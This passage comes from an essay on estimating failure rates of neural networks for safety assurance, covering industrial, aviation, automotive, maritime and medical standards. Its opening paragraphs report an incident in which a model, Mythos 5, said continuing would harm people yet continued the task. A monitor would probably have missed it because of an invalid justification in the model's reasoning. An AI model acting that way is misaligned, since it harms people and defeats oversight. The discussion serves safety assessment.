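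Asking the model cannot replace observing its behavior. In versions of the original incident, Mythos 5 often said, when asked, that continuing would harm real people, but then continued when it resumed the task. A developer who estimated its failure rate from its answers would have got a figure far too low, much as Fischer's calculation gives too low a figure when a network's error bars are too narrow.

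### What can still be estimated for an agent

A failure-rate estimate is easiest to defend when it covers one narrow use. For example, a company that uses a model to sort insurance claims into five categories might fix the model version, instructions, tools and kind of request. This restores a task, a target and an input distribution, and the company can count failures on real claims. Because these claims are ordinary work, they give the model fewer signs that it is being tested. The result does not carry over to the same model with different tools.

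Where the uses are too varied for that, a developer can search records of real use for harmful actions. Anthropic, which disclosed similar incidents of its own, believes that such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs the model to conduct a cyberattack. Searching records of ordinary use could test that belief without raising the question of whether a test resembles real use.

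Such a search can support a bound only if someone knows how often it misses incidents. If it catches a proportion d of them and finds none in N independent records, the upper bound on the incident rate at 95% confidence is about 3/(Nd). A search that catches one in ten incidents therefore gives a bound ten times higher than one that catches them all. Järviniemi and colleagues report Anthropic's conclusion that its monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour in one of those incidents, because the model's reasoning contained an invalid justification for it. Developers can measure d by planting known cases among the records, but some of those cases have to include plausible but invalid justifications.

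Developers can also limit what an agent can do, so that safety depends less on its failure rate. After the incident, AISI began building finer controls on internet access into its tests, along with monitoring that can block an action as it happens. Conventional software can enforce such limits, and assessors know how to review it. However, an agent that keeps searching for a way to finish its task may test the limits far more persistently than random inputs would, so assessors should check that the limits are strong enough to stop an attacker.

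## What standards and regulators accept

In 2001 the UK's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), published *Industrial Use of Safety-Related Artificial Neural Networks*, a review it had commissioned from Paulo Lisboa of Liverpool John Moores University. Lisboa found that companies were already selling networks for cancer screening and for fire detection in office buildings. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved some of the medical products. One was PAPNET, approved in 1995, which searched cervical smears for abnormal cells that human screeners might have missed.

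*Establishing safety criteria for artificial neural networks* claims that networks in safety-critical systems had only advisory roles. That fits PAPNET, which left the diagnosis to a person, but it fits less well with a fire detector that sets off an alarm by itself. Some networks had therefore reached safety-related use before any standard explained how to assess them.

HSE still seems to be working out its approach. In an HSE presentation that does not necessarily reflect the regulator's policy, Chambers (2025) proposes adapting existing industrial safety methods. One is layer of protection analysis, which multiplies the frequency of a dangerous event by the failure probability of each independent safeguard. If one safeguard is a neural network, the analyst must obtain its failure probability by some other method.

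Regulators and standards bodies now mostly ask for a controlled development process and measured performance on representative data. Some allow failure rates to be estimated from testing, and some encourage proof. None of the main ones appears to have adopted Paven and Fischer's calculation, which takes the failure probability from the network's own error bars.

### Functional safety

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 contains very little about artificial intelligence (AI). A table of software design techniques lists "artificial intelligence – fault correction", with no recommendation either way at SIL 1 and "not recommended" at SIL 2 to SIL 4. This entry concerns software that uses AI to correct faults, though engineers often read it as a ban on neural networks. The larger obstacle to using neural networks is that most of the standard's other techniques depend on programmers writing the software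 from a specification, and nobody writes a network's weights that way.

The standard is more open to statistical testing. According to Daniels and Tudor, it recommends probabilistic testing and highly recommends it for validating software at SIL 4. An annex gives guidance, not requirements, for existing software with a record of use. The first three columns below come from that annex, and the last gives the shortest failure-free run that would put the 95% upper limit inside the band.

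| Level (low demand) | Failure-free demands, 95% confidence | Failure-free demands, 99% confidence | Demands needed just to enter the band, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 300 | 460 | 29 |
| SIL 2 | 3,000 | 4,600 | 299 |
| SIL 3 | 30,000 | 46,000 | 2,995 |
| SIL 4 | 300,000 | 460,000 | 29,956 |

The annex calls for about ten times as many demands because it uses the strict end of each band. A network that handled 30,000 demands without a failure would therefore qualify for SIL 3 under the annex, not SIL 4. For continuous operation, SIL 4 requires 3 × 10⁹ failure-free hours at 95% confidence, more than almost any product could accumulate.

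This annex is the closest that a general safety standard comes to accepting a failure probability for a neural network. The probability would come from counting failures in tests, and the assessor would still have to accept that the test demands were representative. Because the annex was written for conventional programs, an assessor could also reasonably refuse to apply it to a network.

Daniels and Tudor think statistical assessment should not apply even to conventional programs. They describe a program whose counter wraps round to zero after 65,535, so that it succeeds 65,535 times in a row and then gives a wrong output on the next run. This objection is weaker for a simple network with fixed weights, which keeps no memory of earlier inputs, although the software around it may.

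Another of their examples applies more directly to networks. A program that mishandles 29 February could start on 1 March 2016, run for 35,040 hours without a failure, and then fail on 29 February 2020. A network can likewise fail when it meets a condition that never arose in the tests.

ISO and IEC addressed AI separately in a 2024 technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469. It sorts uses of AI by their influence on safety, from making decisions inside a safety function to having no effect on one. It also sorts the technology into three classes:

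- Class I covers AI that developers can build and review under existing safety standards.
- Class II covers AI that does not fully meet those standards, but for which other methods can make up the difference.
- Class III covers AI for which no known set of methods is sufficient.

A small network with a proven limit on its output might fall in Class I, while an image classifier would more plausibly belong in Class II or III. The classification helps an assessor decide what extra evidence to request, but it provides no way to convert that evidence into a failure rate. The report treats data drift as a risk for developers to manage. It contains no requirements because it is a technical report. Its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is supposed to add them but was still a draft in 2025.

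In the UK, a developer can also argue from first principles where no suitable standard exists. The Institution of Engineering and Technology, a professional body, says in *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024) that AI methods differ so much from those in conventional standards that developers will need alternative safety arguments. It also says that there are no generally agreed norms yet for good safety practice in AI. A developer can therefore make a statistical argument, but can't know beforehand whether an assessor will accept it.

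The nuclear industry is at a similar stage. NCC Group's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a study written for the UK nuclear regulator, considers how regulation could allow AI in nuclear operations and proposes a route toward adopting it, but does not set acceptance criteria.

### Aviation

Aviation authorities set numerical limits on the probability of failure for aircraft systems, but not for the software inside them. For large airliners, a failure that would destroy the aircraft must be extremely improbable, which usually means a probability below 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. Engineers calculate how much hardware faults contribute to this probability. They assign software a development assurance level instead, and higher levels require more checks.

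Daniels and Tudor quote a warning in DO-178C, the main software standard, that a software level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate". It is therefore unclear how a neural network with a measured failure rate of 10⁻⁴ would fit into the conventional calculation.

The checks do not transfer well to networks either. In *Challenges in Using Neural Networks in Safety-Critical Applications*, Forsberg, Lindén and colleagues give the example of colour images of 512 by 512 pixels. The number of possible images has nearly 1.9 million digits, so developers can train and test on only a tiny fraction of them. Forsberg and colleagues conclude that a network's function can only be described statistically, much as the Aston group had argued. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) says existing standards fall short because development is now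 based on data instead of requirements.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its response learning assurance. It came out of two studies with Daedalean, a Zurich company developing flight software. EASA announced the first study's report in 2020. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau et al., 2024) describes the second study, which ran from July 2020 to May 2021 and used a system that detects other aircraft in camera images.

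The studies replace the usual V-shaped development process with a W-shaped one. In the usual process, engineers work down from requirements to code and back up through tests. The W adds a loop for data and training in the middle:

1. Engineers derive requirements for the network from those of the aircraft system.
2. They collect and label separate data for training, validation and testing.
3. They decide how to train the network and choose between candidates, then train it.
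4. They evaluate the chosen network on the test data and study its failures.
5. They convert it to run on the aircraft's hardware and check that it still performs as well.
6. They independently verify that the data met the requirements and that everyone used them correctly.

Paven would have known most of this, although he gave less attention to hardware. Cima and colleagues consider it fundamental that performance guarantees still hold once the network is installed on the aircraft. For example, if a developer rounds the weights to fit a smaller chip, the installed network differs slightly from the one that passed the test.

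EASA has since expanded this work into general guidance. Issue 02 of its concept paper, published in 2024, covers networks that assist people or work with them. EASA asks applicants for quantifiable limits on how much worse a network could perform on new data, but does not set a single value for all of them. EASA proposed Issue 03 on 3 June 2026. According to EASA, it adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the results of its actions, and advanced automation that may have no human operator present.

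None of this is binding yet. EASA began the formal process with NPA 2025-07, a proposal on trustworthy AI in aviation. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported a three-month consultation and a plan for a second proposal in 2026 that would apply the framework to each branch of aviation.

The proposal responds to the EU's AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to use sufficiently representative data and be appropriately accurate, but doesn't define a maximum failure probability. EASA (2026), in a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, likewise suggests asking how a developer selected and labelled the data, whether the data are representative, and whether the network performs well enough for its intended function. EASA wants the amount of evidence to match the risk. A tool needs its own qualification if people rely on its outputs without full,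 independent checks, but may not need it if someone does those checks.

### Generalisation bounds

EASA asks for generalisation bounds, which come from statistical learning theory. Such a bound is an upper limit on a network's error rate on new inputs, calculated from its error rate on examples it has already seen. It holds with a stated confidence, assuming both sets of inputs are drawn independently from the same distribution.

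Suppose someone chooses a single function before looking at the data. Let Ê be its error rate on N examples and E its true error rate. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that E exceeds Ê by more than g is at most exp(−2Ng²).

Training, however, picks one function from many candidates. With M candidates, the chance that at least one of them looks better than it is by more than g is at most M exp(−2Ng²). Setting this equal to a small risk δ and solving for g gives, with confidence 1 − δ,

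E ≤ Ê + √[(ln M + ln(1/δ)) / 2N]

A computer stores each weight in a limited number of bits, so M is finite. With W weights of 32 bits each, M is at most 2³²ᵂ, so ln M is at most about 22.2W. The table shows how far the true error rate could exceed the observed one at 95% confidence.

| Network | Examples | Largest excess over the observed error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 73 weights, error measured on training data | 10,000 | 28 percentage points |
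| 73 weights, error measured on training data | 1 million | 2.8 percentage points |
| 25 million weights, error measured on training data | 1 million | 1,665 percentage points |
| Any size, error measured on fresh test data | 10,000 | 1.2 percentage points |

An error rate cannot exceed 100%, so the third bound gives no information. Reducing it to 1 percentage point would require about 2.8 trillion training examples. Other classical bounds replace ln M with a different measure of the network's flexibility, but they also give no information when the weights far outnumber the examples.

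The bounds are loose because they have to cover every function that training might have produced. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained standard image networks on pictures with random labels. The networks learned the labels almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new pictures. A bound that depends only on the size of the network and the amount of data has to allow for this outcome, even when the labels are correct.

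Newer bounds use more information about the trained network and can be much tighter. In 2017, Gintare Dziugaite and Daniel Roy obtained a bound of about 16% on the error of a small network that sorted handwritten digits into two groups. Its measured error was about 3%. The bound was an improvement, but it was too loose for a safety case that requires 10⁻⁴.

The problem doesn't affect the bound in the bottom row of the table, because only one candidate remains after training. M is therefore 1, and the number of weights no longer matters. If the network makes no errors on the 10,000 test examples, the failure-free bound of about 3/N is even tighter, at 0.03%. For a large network, then, the most useful generalisation bound is a test result, and it has the same limits as any other test result.

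The EASA and Daedalean studies use such bounds as one part of a larger argument. Cima and colleagues explain that test results, including any performance guarantee and the failures found, can be used in the safety assessment of the whole system. They warn that testing several networks on the same data can invalidate the guarantee. In the formula, choosing the best of ten networks raises M from 1 to 10 and the excess from 1.2 to 1.6 percentage points.

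They also call it a prerequisite that inputs in operation follow the distribution identified during development. The first study therefore supplemented the guarantees with monitors that check inputs during flight and filters that combine successive estimates. This is sensible, but the bound then supports a claim about the aircraft only if the monitors and filters work, which requires separate evidence. The second report states that it creates no expectations about future certification.

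EASA later funded a research project, MLEAP, on generalisation, robustness and the completeness of data. According to EASA, one of the project's results is a grid to help developers choose methods for checking whether a data set is complete and representative. Using the grid gives developers better support for their judgements about the data, but it can't supply examples of conditions that nobody has recorded.

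### From an error rate to a flight hour

Developers also have to connect the error rate on test data to the hourly failure limits for aircraft. *Safety Process for AI-based Application* (Dalla Corte, 2026), a master's thesis with Leonardo Helicopters, addresses this for regression, the task for which Paven designed his calculation. Its example is a network that helps a helicopter line up with a runway.

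Dalla Corte's thesis proposes the exceedance rate, the share of outputs that go beyond an acceptable threshold. It sets one requirement for overall performance, another for local performance and a third for what the operation can tolerate. The local requirement is useful because a good average can hide a dangerous region. The thesis leaves converting the rate to a failure probability per flight hour to future work, which is hard because successive errors are related and other equipment may correct them. At one output a second, an exceedance rate of 10⁻⁴ would mean an excessive error about every three hours. These errors might be harmless or fatal, depending on how long each one lasts.

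The aviation industry is writing its own process standard, SAE ARP6983/EUROCAE ED-324. Forsberg and colleagues date the committees behind it to 2019. The drafts mainly cover networks that finish learning before approval, and set requirements for managing data, training and verification. Like DO-178C, the standard is meant to provide assurance through the development process, so following it will not give a developer a failure rate for the network.

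Formal proof can supply part of the evidence for a network. In 2023 EASA and Collins Aerospace published a study of formal methods for learning assurance, using a network that estimates the remaining life of a mechanical bearing. Engineers can specify useful properties for such a network, for example that a small change in the input should not change the estimate much. Proving this property would help show robustness, but an applicant would still need measured data to show that the estimates were accurate.

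A good process alone may also not be enough for the most critical functions. Daniels and Tudor report that, for conventional flight controls, EASA does not accept development and quality assurance as the only protection against a shared error that could disable all the controls. Accepting less protection for a network would be strange, because its errors are harder to trace. Forsberg and colleagues reach a similar view and propose surrounding the network with several different monitors. They conclude that only the most valuable uses of networks would justify the effort.

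### Road vehicles and ships

The car industry's main functional safety standard, ISO 26262, deals with faults, such as a broken sensor or a programming error. A camera system can also miss a pedestrian without any such fault. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers this case under the name safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). Hazards Forum summarises SOTIF as covering situations where a system performs as intended but still creates a hazard.

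Developers who follow ISO 21448 sort driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. They test the known hazardous scenarios and look for unknown ones through varied simulation and driving. They also set an acceptance criterion for the remaining risk, and show that they have met it by reaching a validation target, such as a number of hours of driving without a hazardous event.

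This comes close to accepting a failure rate, but the rate normally applies to a function of the whole vehicle, and the developer has to choose and justify the target. The standard also handles unknown scenarios well, because it requires developers to look for gaps in the data rather than assume that a large sample has none. However, it can't show them how many unknown scenarios remain.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. Developers derive safety requirements for the AI system, including requirements for its data, and then argue from evidence that the system meets them. The data requirements cover how well a data set represents the intended driving conditions. Error rates can serve as evidence, but the document sets no universal threshold for them. It is a publicly available specification, a provisional document that ISO may later make a full standard.

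Shipping has moved in the same direction since Lloyd's Register helped with the Aston project. The company's 2017 code for unmanned marine systems sets goals and performance requirements and lets owners choose how to meet them. In 2023, the Norwegian classification society DNV published DNV-RP-0671, a recommended practice on AI-enabled systems. Under it, the developer supports claims about the system with evidence, including evidence about the data. Neither document gives a standard failure probability for a neural network.

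The International Maritime Organization planned to adopt a voluntary code for autonomous cargo ships in May 2026, with a mandatory code to take effect in 2032. These codes concern the safety of the whole ship, so an owner who relies on a network to detect other vessels will still need to decide what evidence to collect about the network.

### Medical devices

Medical regulators are more willing to approve a network based on measured error rates. For a diagnostic product, the FDA usually expects the developer to state targets for sensitivity and specificity before the main study begins. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive, and specificity is the share of people without it who test negative. Setting the targets in advance prevents the developer from choosing whichever measure looks best afterward.

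IDx-DR illustrates such a claim. In April 2018 the FDA authorised it to screen adults with diabetes for retinopathy, damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. It was the first device the FDA authorised to make a screening decision without a clinician also interpreting the image. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in 12 months.

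Michael Abràmoff and colleagues reported the main trial in 2018. They enrolled 900 people at ten primary care clinics and compared the software's results with those of an expert reading centre that had more detailed images. The targets were 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. The FDA's figures cover the 819 people with usable results:

| | Patients | Correct results | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
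| More than mild retinopathy | 198 | 173 | 87.4% |
| No more than mild retinopathy | 621 | 556 | 89.5% |

The software therefore missed 25 of the 198 patients it was supposed to refer. If each of the 198 patients counts as a demand, the probability of failure on demand is 12.6%, with a 95% interval from about 8% to 18%. Even SIL 1 requires less than 10%. The observed sensitivity exceeded the target, but a true sensitivity of 82% is consistent with the data.

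The figure again depends on what counts as a demand. Suppose a clinic screens 10,000 people, of whom 1,000 have more than mild retinopathy. The software would miss about 126 of those 1,000, or 1.3% of everyone screened, and wrongly refer about 940 others. Of the roughly 8,200 people it cleared, about 1.5% would have more than mild retinopathy.

It was still reasonable for the FDA to authorise the device. Retinopathy usually develops slowly, so the next yearly test may catch a case that the software misses. The FDA also noted that about half of people with diabetes do not see an eye doctor every year, so for many patients the alternative was no examination. There is no such second chance when a valve on a pressure vessel fails to close. The authorisation shows that a regulator will let a network act autonomously on the basis of a few hundred relevant cases, but only because the consequences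 of a single error were limited.

The FDA addressed representativeness partly by restricting use. The trial took place in the kind of clinic where staff would use the product, with the same model of camera. The product was not meant for patients with certain existing eye conditions or symptoms. Like an operational design domain, these limits make it more likely that the trial results apply in practice, although ten clinics can't represent every group of patients or every way of taking a poor photograph.

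The FDA can also approve later changes in advance. Congress gave it explicit authority to do this in December 2022, and the agency published final guidance for AI-enabled devices in December 2024. A developer can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the intended changes, how the developer will make and test them, and what risks they might introduce. If the FDA accepts the plan, the developer can release an updated network without applying again, as long as the network meets the agreed criteria.

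This spares developers from filing another application each time retraining significantly changes the network. But a small test may not reveal that the new network is worse. Suppose an update reduced the true sensitivity of a product like IDx-DR to 82%, and the plan required an observed sensitivity of at least 85% on 198 new patients with the disease. The worse version would have about a one in eight chance of passing. A developer who planned frequent updates would need a larger test for each one.
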